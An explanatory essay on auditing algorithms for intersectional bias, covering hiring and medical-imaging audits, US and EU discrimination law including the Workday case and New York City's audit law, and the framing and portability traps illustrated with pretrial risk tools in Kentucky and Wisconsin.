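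Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But American guidelines apply that threshold to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.80 that was statistically significant after correction. About a quarter of the applications from Black people went to positions with such a disparity.

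These figures are for race alone. Gender was missing for more than half of the applicants and race for about 60%, so a breakdown by both would cover only a minority of them. The games contained no names to swap, so a paired-résumé test could not have found the disparities. But Bommasani and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gap is due to unfair treatment of equally suitable people, which is also an open question in lawsuits such as the one against the screening company Workday.

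### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

Auditors of medical software can usually compare its output with a diagnosis. For chest X-rays, the most worrying mistake is underdiagnosis, or telling an ill patient that they are healthy, because the patient may then go untreated. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) found that image classifiers missed illness more often in under-served groups, and more often still in some intersections of those groups, such as Hispanic women.

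Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, have since reached the accuracy of specialists. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared one with board-certified radiologists on 666 X-rays. Given a random X-ray that showed fluid around the lungs and a random one that did not, the model gave the higher score to the one with fluid 93.8% of the time. The figures for two other conditions were 91.7% and 91.9%, and the model did as well as the radiologists or better. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did, and Black women were among the groups it underdiagnosed most often.

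How much of such a gap comes from the software is disputed, because it depends on the labels used as correct answers. Large X-ray collections often take their labels from radiologists' written reports, which can be wrong or ambiguous. Suppose a system misses 10% of ill patients in every group and never diagnoses a healthy patient as ill. If 10 of the 100 Black women labelled ill are actually healthy, the system will correctly call those 10 healthy and miss 9 of the other 90. Its measured underdiagnosis rate for them will be 19%, compared with 10% for a group with perfect labels. Labels can also hide a real gap. If doctors overlooked an illness more often in Black women, the dataset would list those patients as healthy, and the software's failure to detect the illness would not be counted as a mistake.

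Careful labeling by several radiologists reduces the problem but is expensive, so test sets labeled this way are small. Splitting 666 X-rays by race and sex leaves few images for the smaller groups, and even fewer that show a given disease.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, tested whether the features a model extracted from chest X-rays differed by patients' sex and race. Using 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients, they found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons. These differences are not in themselves bias, since men's and women's chests do differ, but the model could use them to treat the groups differently, so the team also measured how well it detected disease in each group.

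*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* applied the paired-résumé design to cases with known diagnoses. Researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published cases, each in eight versions that differed in the patient's stated race and sex. With a basic prompt, there were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. Six of these were differences by race among female patients when the models worked from images. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, they found no significant differences. This is encouraging, but Karvonen and Marks found that a similar improvement in hiring disappeared when they added one more instruction.

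### How these audits differ from Gender Shades

Like Buolamwini and Gebru, most of these auditors tested systems from outside by controlling the inputs and comparing the outputs. The audits that reported results for all four groups also found patterns that did not appear in the separate results for race and gender.

The main difference is what the auditors held constant. The parliamentary portraits showed different people, so researchers spent years trying to work out whether skin, hair or something else caused the errors. In a paired-résumé test, only the name changes, so auditors can immediately attribute a gap in scores to it. But they have no correct score to compare with the model's, as they had a label for every portrait. If a model gives a Black man 79 and an identical white man 80, the audit cannot show which score is wrong. A model that gave everyone 80 would pass, although it would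 be useless for choosing whom to interview.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses part of this problem with résumés that are plainly strong or weak for the job, and nameless copies of them. The copies can show whether a gap comes from a penalty or a bonus. One Gemini model rated a weak résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none, while a Claude model rated a strong résumé higher with either a male or a female name. Comparing only named applicants would have missed both effects. Nameless résumés are an imperfect baseline, though, because real applications nearly always have names, so a model may treat a nameless one as odd or incomplete.

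## Discrimination law and rules for intersectional testing

A hiring audit can show that software shortlists one group less often than another, but that does not make the software illegal. American employment law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse on purpose because of a protected attribute. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in AI*, describe two ways to prove the link: the attribute was a "motivating factor" in the decision, or the decision would have been different without it. Disparate impact, the theory Moore used against Hughes Helicopters, requires no proof of intent. A Title VII case of this kind has three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991:

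1. The worker identifies a particular practice, such as a test, and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, is a screen for the first step. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. In 1979 the agencies told employers to compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but said they need not compare Black women with white women or Black men. They reasoned that neutral criteria with no adverse impact on a race or a sex were unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. That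 reasoning can fail, as it did for the employer whose ratios were 0.80 by sex, 0.80 by race and 0.60 for Black women.

Fairness metrics bear mostly on the first step. Suppose a lifting test passes 50% of men and 30% of women. The ratio is 0.60 whether the job is in a warehouse or a call centre, but only the warehouse has much chance of justifying the test. Metrics can also be too lenient if they measure only final outcomes. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, and the state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The final promotion rates showed no disadvantage for Black candidates, but the Supreme Court let those who had failed the test challenge it.

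The 1991 statute also forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex, so an engineer could not legally equalise selection rates by giving Black women a lower cut-off score. Training methods that look for a fairer model with one cut-off for everyone are more promising. If one of them produces an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates, a worker could offer that model as the less discriminatory alternative.

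### Combined claims after General Motors

Four years after the General Motors ruling, a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, took the opposite view of claims combining race and sex in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied several times for promotion at a non-profit agency in Texas, and every job had gone to a man or to a woman who was not Black. The trial court rejected her claims, noting that the latest job had gone to a Black man and that women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory posts. The appeals court held that fair treatment of Black men and white women is no defence to a claim of discrimination against Black women.

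The Fifth Circuit read the "or" in Title VII's list of attributes as covering any combination of them. It also relied on "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer singles out some women by a further trait. In 1971 the Supreme Court had ruled that a company could not turn away mothers of young children while hiring fathers in the same position. The Fifth Circuit thought it would be illogical to protect those mothers but not Black women, since race, unlike parenthood, is itself a protected attribute. It sent Jefferies's combined claim back to the trial court to be heard, without finding that discrimination had occurred.

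A federal court in Washington, D.C., shared Judge Wangelin's worry about endless subgroups. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), it accepted *Jefferies* but allowed plaintiffs to add only one further attribute, for fear of turning discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra".

Maivân Clech Lâm, a scholar of Vietnamese and French descent, applied to direct a Pacific Asian law programme at the University of Hawaiʻi. The trial court dismissed her claim over the university's first search because the law school had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman. In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), the Ninth Circuit revived that claim and sent it to trial, but upheld the university's win on her claim over a later search. The judges cited Crenshaw and observed that Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share. Courts hearing a claim of race and sex bias therefore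 had to decide "whether the employer discriminates on the basis of that combination of factors". *Lam's Legacy*, a student note in the *California Law Review*, treats the opinion as the strongest endorsement of intersectionality by a federal appeals court.

Under a footnote in *Lam*, an employer's good treatment of Black men and white women is irrelevant to a Black woman's claim, but its bad treatment of Black men can support her claim. A statistician who borrows information from related groups would let both kinds of evidence affect the estimate. The court's asymmetry makes sense for a different task, stopping an employer from using its record with one group to excuse what it did to another.

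### Older women at a casino

Title VII does not cover age. A separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, protects workers aged 40 and over. Older women were therefore unsure which statute covered a claim combining sex and age until *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC* (2020), in which the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to allow "sex-plus-age" claims under Title VII. The new owner of a Colorado casino had laid off about 60 of its 106 workers, and eight women over 40 said the owner had targeted older women.

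The judges held that such a woman must compare herself with a man of her age. If the employer would have kept him, her sex helped cause the dismissal, even if her age mattered more. She does not have to show that the employer mistreated older women as a group. The judges took this focus on the individual from *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which the Supreme Court had decided a month earlier.

This differs from both of the usual measures of intersectional disadvantage, which are the excess over the sum of the separate effects and the ratio to the best-treated group. Suppose a firm dismisses 10% of younger men, 20% of younger women, 30% of older men and 40% of older women. The effects of age and sex add, so the excess is zero, but an older woman whom the firm would have kept if she were a man still has a claim. The ratio would compare her group with younger men, which mixes the effect of age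 with that of sex.

The plaintiffs' statistics made a similar mistake. They reported a p-value of 0.012 for the dismissals of older women, but had calculated it on a workforce that included younger people. The casino might simply have been dismissing older workers of both sexes, so the judges threw out the claim of intentional sex discrimination. (They also misread the p-value as a 98.8% chance that the dismissals were not random. It is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if they were random.)

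The correct comparison would not have helped much. On one version of the complaint's contradictory figures, the casino dismissed 16 of 22 older women (73%) and 10 of 18 older men (56%). The women kept their jobs at 0.61 times the men's rate, well below four-fifths. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.21, so chance could easily explain the gap. The disparate-impact claim survived because the casino had disputed only whether the law allowed such a claim.

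### What American courts have not settled

The Supreme Court has never directly ruled on combined claims under Title VII. *Lam's Legacy* finds that even trial courts bound by *Lam* disagree about claims that combine traits protected by different statutes. One court let a Black man over 40 bring a combined race and age claim against Home Depot, while others have split such claims by statute. The disagreement matters because the statutes have different defences. An employer can justify a disparate impact on older workers by a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity. It is unclear which defence would apply to software that rejects mainly older Black applicants.

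According to *Lam's Legacy*, workers who allege intersectional discrimination lose 96% of their cases, and those who allege a single kind lose 73%. The difference may arise partly because courts are reluctant to accept intersectional claims, and partly because people with weak evidence tend to list every ground that might apply.

### The federal retreat and the Workday case

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the three-step test for disparate impact still applies in court. Workers can still sue,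 but the government is less likely to gather evidence for them, which is a serious loss when that evidence is inside a vendor's software.

A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

The best-known private case began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who reports anxiety and depression, as Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) recounts. He says that employers using the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday answers that its customers make the decisions and that its tools consider only qualifications. Judge Rita Lin has not yet decided whether the software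 discriminates, but she has made several rulings on who can sue and for what:

- In 2024 she held that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. She rejected the argument that it was an employment agency, Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.
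- In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this as a low bar, and notes that the EEOC had backed Mobley.
- In March 2026 she held that the age statute's disparate-impact rule protects job applicants as well as employees. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, HR Dive (2026) reports.
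- In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, even for jobs outside the state, and a claim that the software picks up signs of disability such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

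More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that claim and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the classes would cover millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers. It also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them for itself. The hearing is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

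Mobley's case makes separate claims of race, age and disability discrimination. None of Lin's rulings depended on whether the software treats older Black men worse than older white men or younger Black men. Group litigation makes that question harder to raise, because the plaintiffs must show what they have in common, and the age claim groups together people over 40 of every race.

### New York City's audit law

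New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires the kind of table that the 1979 federal guidance said employers could skip. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion in the city. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one consideration among several can therefore decide that the law does not apply.

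A covered employer needs an audit by an independent auditor no more than a year before it uses the tool. It has to publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. With two sexes and the seven racial and ethnic categories that federal reporting uses, the last table has up to 14 rows. Suppose the employer in the earlier example has 400 applicants in each of its four groups, plus 20 Native American women:

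| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Native American women | 20 | 5 | 25% | May be omitted |

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to justify this and still report the group's size and selection rate. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage, because the reliability of a selection rate depends on how many people are in the group. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, an auditor may omit a group of 199, even though its selection rate is known to within about six or seven points. The auditor has to include the ratio for a group of six in a pool of 200, where two selections would be compatible with a true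 rate anywhere from 4% to 78%.

Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss a gap among the top scorers. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants and all of them are men.

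The rules also let employers share an audit that pools several companies' data. Pooling can hide disparities. In Bommasani and colleagues' hiring records, the overall ratio for Black applicants was acceptable despite significant disparities in some positions. The law does not cover age or disability, so no audit under it would have tested two of Mobley's three claims.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied and may keep using the tool, though the figure could help someone sue under other laws. Even a ratio of 0.90 does not protect the employer from a disparate-impact claim.

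For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit may have no covered tool or may have decided that its tool is not covered. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence that the tools are fair, since employers with bad results have an incentive to decide that the law does not apply to them.

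Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, but the city has done little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool did not reach the right department.

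### European equality law and the AI Act

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. These rules are spread over several directives, which member states must write into national law. The directive on race covers work, education, and goods and services. Those on sex cover work and most goods and services, but the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. If a bank's software refuses a loan to a disabled Black woman, she can therefore rely on EU rules about race and sex, but she is protected against disability discrimination only if national law goes further.

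The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion to the General Motors ruling in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). A pension scheme paid benefits to a surviving spouse or civil partner only if the couple had married or registered before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when David Parris was already over 60, so no gay man of his age could have qualified. The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation or by age. It then held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did so separately.

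Newer directives name intersectional discrimination. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to implement by June 2026, defines it as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, and lets courts take it into account in pay cases. But the directive does not require employers to collect data on protected grounds other than sex. An employer's pay report can therefore show a small gap between women and men even when the gap for Black women is large. Two directives from 2024 call on equality bodies, the national offices that help victims of discrimination, to give attention to intersectional cases. None of these laws creates a general right to sue over discrimination on combined grounds.

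The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself. Most systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or identify faces remotely are classed as high-risk. Their developers will have to check training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take steps to correct them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. If other data would not be enough to find and correct bias, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health under strict safeguards, so they have one less excuse for not testing combinations of attributes.

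The Act, however, sets no fairness metric or threshold and does not require results for combinations of protected characteristics. A developer could cite *Parris* to argue that a gap confined to one combination is not discrimination that EU law prohibits. An opponent could reply that the duty also covers harm to fundamental rights, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination "on any ground". Courts will not have to decide soon, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

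## The abstraction argument and the framing and portability traps

An audit under New York City's law records how often a hiring tool selects people from each group, but not how often employers then hire them. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object that most research in fair-ML, the field that builds and tests fairness definitions for machine learning, also leaves out what happens after a tool produces its output. They blame abstraction, programmers' ordinary practice of describing a program by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else.

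Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi wrote as members of the field they were criticising. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had helped develop one of the paper's examples, a 2015 method for removing bias from training data. The five considered most individual fair-ML papers excellent on their own terms, but objected to the field's general method.

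### Can a part be fair?

The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice.
2. A machine learning model is only one part of such a system, which also contains people, institutions and rules.
3. Anyone who calls the model fair without reference to that system therefore makes an "abstraction error", because they credit a part with a property of the whole.

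The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because parts can have properties that matter to the whole. Safety is a property of a car with a driver on a road, but engineers still test brakes separately, because bad brakes are dangerous whoever drives. Similarly, if a bail tool wrongly marks Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants, that is worth knowing before any judge sees a score.

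But brakes are an easy case because engineers know what drivers do with a brake pedal, and a shorter stopping distance nearly always makes a car safer. A judge may follow a risk score, ignore it or do the opposite, so a more equal score can lead to less equal decisions. Suppose a judge follows a tool's advice for white defendants but releases Black defendants 10 percentage points less often than it recommends. If the tool recommends releasing 80% of Black defendants and 70% of white defendants, the judge releases 70% of each group. If an engineer adjusts the tool to recommend releasing 70% of both groups, the judge releases 60% of Black defendants and 70% of white defendants.

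In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) take a more moderate view of abstraction. They point out that large organisations cannot work without it, since a caseworker and a data scientist each need only some of the details. In their view, problems arise when an abstraction leaves out context that matters. They borrow from safety engineering the idea that harm emerges from interactions between technical parts, people and institutions. This idea is compatible with testing the parts.

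The argument is stronger as a claim about evidence than as a claim about categories. A test of a model can support a conclusion about how people will be treated only when combined with assumptions about how others will use the model's output, and those assumptions need testing too. Selbst and colleagues' practical advice fits this version because they ask researchers to widen their tests and state their limits, rather than stop testing.

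### Three frames for a bail tool

They name five abstraction traps. The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that one wants to be fair, and the portability trap is the reuse of a tool in a setting it does not fit. (The formalism, ripple effect and solutionism traps concern the definition of fairness, the effects of a tool on the people around it, and whether to build one at all.)

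To explain the framing trap, they distinguish three ways of drawing a boundary around a system:

| Frame | What it includes | Questions about a bail tool |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model, judged by how well its outputs match the recorded outcomes | How often does it correctly predict a missed hearing? |
| Data | The choice of inputs and outcomes, and people's protected attributes | Does it make more mistakes about Black defendants? Is a missed hearing the right thing to predict? |
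| Sociotechnical | The people and institutions that act on the output | Whom does the court release? |

Nobody can define fairness in the algorithmic frame, because that frame contains no information about groups. Statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration belong to the data frame. The widest frame covers the sociotechnical system, which is the technology together with the people, institutions and rules that make it work. In this frame, the decisions of those people and institutions also have to be fair.

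A bail tool typically estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, and sometimes the risk of a new crime. The court, by contrast, decides whether to release the person on a promise to return, set bail or order detention. In most places the score is only advice to a judge. A vendor might guarantee that a tool's recommendations differ by no more than a certain amount between races, but the judge's decisions can break that guarantee.

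Suppose a tool recommends release for exactly 70% of every group. The judge overrides it in both directions, but most often to detain Black men:

| | White defendants | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Tool recommends release | 700 | 350 | 350 |
| Judge detains them anyway | 70 | 35 | 140 |
| Tool recommends detention | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Judge releases them anyway | 60 | 15 | 15 |
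| **Released in the end** | **690 (69%)** | **330 (66%)** | **225 (45%)** |

The tool has perfect statistical parity, but the court releases 69% of white defendants and 55.5% of Black defendants. The combined figure for Black defendants understates the disparity for Black men, because Black women are released almost as often as white defendants.

A judge can also break the guarantee while applying one rule to everyone. Suppose the tool scores people from 1 to 10 and recommends release for scores of 6 or less, which 70% of each race receive. The vendor's guarantee holds at that threshold, but a cautious judge might release only people who score 4 or less. If 60% of white defendants but only 45% of Black defendants score that low, the judge creates a 15-point gap in release rates.

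### How judges responded in Kentucky

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk by an existing risk score. To calculate the score, court officers asked twelve yes-or-no questions about each defendant and added up the points, to a maximum of 24. A pending case added 7 points and a prior felony conviction added 1. Judges learned only whether the result was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* Just before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges set no money bail in only 32% of them.

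Megan Stevenson first studied the reform by comparing trends before and after it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation, which judges now received only for scores below 14. She compared the change in decisions for those scores with the change for scores of 14 and above. The data covered 142,089 cases with white or Black defendants. Before the law, judges set no money bail for about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

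If judges had followed the recommendation every time, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores similarly, but afterwards the white defendants in this group were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail.

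This is good evidence for the framing trap, because the scoring formula was the same before and after June 2011. A fairness test of the score would have given much the same result in May as in July, even though the gap in judges' decisions widened. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the judges' incentives rather than their predictions. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature.

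Part of the change may be due to the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright (2025) allows for this in a revised version of the paper and estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% near the cut-off, compared with about 50% in the earlier version. The revision has no section on race, so the racial estimates come from the earlier analysis. Avoiding money bail is also not the same as being released, since some defendants given money bail can pay it and go free.

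### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court hearings. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and eight facts about criminal history but not race or gender. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The printout included a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that costs nothing unless the person breaks it.

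The early data covered 1,891 people. Judges gave 705 signature bonds with the score and 705 without it, in groups of almost equal size. The researchers found little overall effect on decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences, but some sign that the score widened an existing gap in favour of women. They did not estimate separate effects for white and non-white women because there were too few of them. Their published counts nevertheless allow a rough comparison of how often each group received a signature bond:

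| Group | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 79.0% of 81 | 91.8% of 73 |
| White women | 79.1% of 115 | 79.4% of 131 |
| Non-white men | 71.3% of 366 | 70.1% of 368 |
| White men | 75.9% of 381 | 73.4% of 376 |
| Everyone | 74.8% of 943 | 74.4% of 948 |

Nearly all of the increase for women came from non-white women. Because the groups are so small, the 13-point rise has a margin of error that runs from about 2 to 24 points, and correcting for four comparisons would widen that range to include zero. The result is a reason to look at this combination in the full data, but it isn't evidence that the score helps non-white women.

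In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges in the trial followed the recommendation about 70% of the time, and that having it did not significantly change their error rates for any race or gender. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) finds, from the same trial, that the recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge. Getting judges to follow a tool's recommendations therefore does not always improve decisions.

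Other research suggests that the quality of overrides varies. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some did better than the algorithm, apparently by considering aggravating circumstances that it could not. Less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. In Virginia, judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. A review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools changed racial disparities, but also few good studies. Kentucky's judges widened a racial gap after receiving recommendations, while Dane County's apparently did not. The framing trap is therefore a real risk, but its size has to be measured in each place.

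### Measuring errors in the decision

Release rates are easy to compare. Error rates are harder, because nobody finds out whether a detained person would have committed a crime after release. Imai and colleagues deal with this by considering both possibilities for each person. Let Y(1) = 1 if the person would commit a new crime even after the judge ordered detention, and Y(0) = 1 if they would do so after release. This gives three types of case:

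- Safe: Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 0. The person commits no crime either way.
- Preventable: Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1. Detention prevents a crime.
- Risky: Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 1. The person commits a crime either way.

The researchers assume that detention never causes a crime, which rules out a fourth type. Under this approach, decisions are fair if people of the same type have the same chance of detention whatever their race or gender. Detaining a larger share of safe Black defendants than of safe white defendants would be unfair. This is similar to a gap in false positive rates, but it compares the judge's decisions instead of the scores.

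Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, so the researchers estimate how common each type is by comparing people with similar records who received different decisions. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the later behaviour. Judges also had police accounts of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, so the team checked how much its results would change if the assumption failed. Researchers can address a better question with the wider frame, but they have to make more assumptions than they would to tabulate the tool's errors.

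### Moving a fairness method from hiring to bail

Programmers value reusable code. Machine learning encourages reuse by classifying problems by task, so the same method for yes-or-no predictions can be applied to loan defaults, bad hires and reoffending. Fair-ML researchers have often treated a definition of fairness the same way, as a module they can attach to any classifier.

Suppose an engineer writes a module for a hiring tool that equalises the share of suitable applicants who get an interview. It doesn't limit interviews for unsuitable applicants, because each one takes only an hour of the employer's time. The engineer then adds the module to a bail tool that flags people who are likely to miss court, so that judges can detain them. The module ensures that the tool flags the same share of future absentees in each racial group, say 80%. But it doesn't prevent the tool from also flagging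 25% of the Black defendants who would have turned up, compared with 10% of the white ones. This mistake is more serious than an unnecessary interview, because it can keep a defendant in jail for weeks. Keith White, whose case McKay describes, spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500.

Fairness methods also rely on assumptions that hold in some settings and fail in others. Selbst and colleagues mention the assumptions that groups are broadly alike with respect to the task and that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter. An employer who thinks past discrimination kept able people out of a trade may reasonably assume that the groups are alike and equalise their selection rates. A court that treats new arrests as a record of new crimes assumes the data are accurate, which is risky if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others.

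Engineers can use domain adaptation to adjust a model trained on one population to suit another, for example by giving more weight to training records that resemble the new population. The method represents each setting by a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which describes how common each combination of features X and outcome Y is. If a new county has more young defendants, the method can allow for that.

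But two counties could have the same joint distribution when they adopt a tool and use it very differently. One might respond to a high score with text reminders and a lift to court, and the other with jail. The tool would initially make the same mistakes about the same kinds of people in both counties. A false alarm would lead to a lift in one county and jail in the other, and P(X, Y) does not include that difference. Selbst and colleagues therefore accept that domain adaptation makes models somewhat more portable, but deny that it can represent a change of social context.

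### Scripts and evidence from new settings

They also draw on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there. The engineers had assumed different standards for electrical connections, and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich called such built-in assumptions about users "scripts". A bail tool's script might include a judge who reads the score, has time to question it and can send a defendant to a supervision programme, but a court without such a programme could not follow that script.

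Kentucky shows that a tool's script can fail even within one state. Albright found that most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When the analysis allowed each judge a separate response, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer significant. Black people made up under 5% of defendants in more than half of the state's counties, but over 30% in a few. Judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded 4.1 points less to the recommendation. They may have felt that it gave them less political cover in racially mixed places. But the link with caseload was not statistically significant after controlling for rural counties, so something else about those places may explain it.

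Hiring software can also be fair under the developer's conditions but unfair in use. For example, Karvonen and Marks found that an instruction not to discriminate stopped working once they added details about a company.

There is little direct evidence on the portability of risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing studies cannot establish how tools would perform outside the places studied. They cite a review of 11 studies of pretrial tools in which accuracy was generally similar across racial groups, although three found less accurate predictions for defendants of colour. Because the studies differ in both tool and place, they do not show how much one tool's fairness changes when it is used somewhere new. They also rely mostly on predictive parity, which can hold even when false positive rates differ widely between groups.

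This evidence justifies retesting a tool in each new setting, but not Selbst and colleagues' stronger claim that a move to a different context will always disrupt fair outcomes. Some generators failed in West Africa, but others could still work there, and a tool could be as fair in a second county as in the first.

### Where to stop widening the boundary

Their remedy for the framing trap is what the sociologist John Law calls heterogeneous engineering, which means designing for people and institutions as well as the technology. A mobile phone, for instance, depends on masts, chargers, network companies and regulators. The designer of a bail tool would find out how judges use its scores and specify whether the fairness criterion applies to the risk estimate or to the decision to detain.

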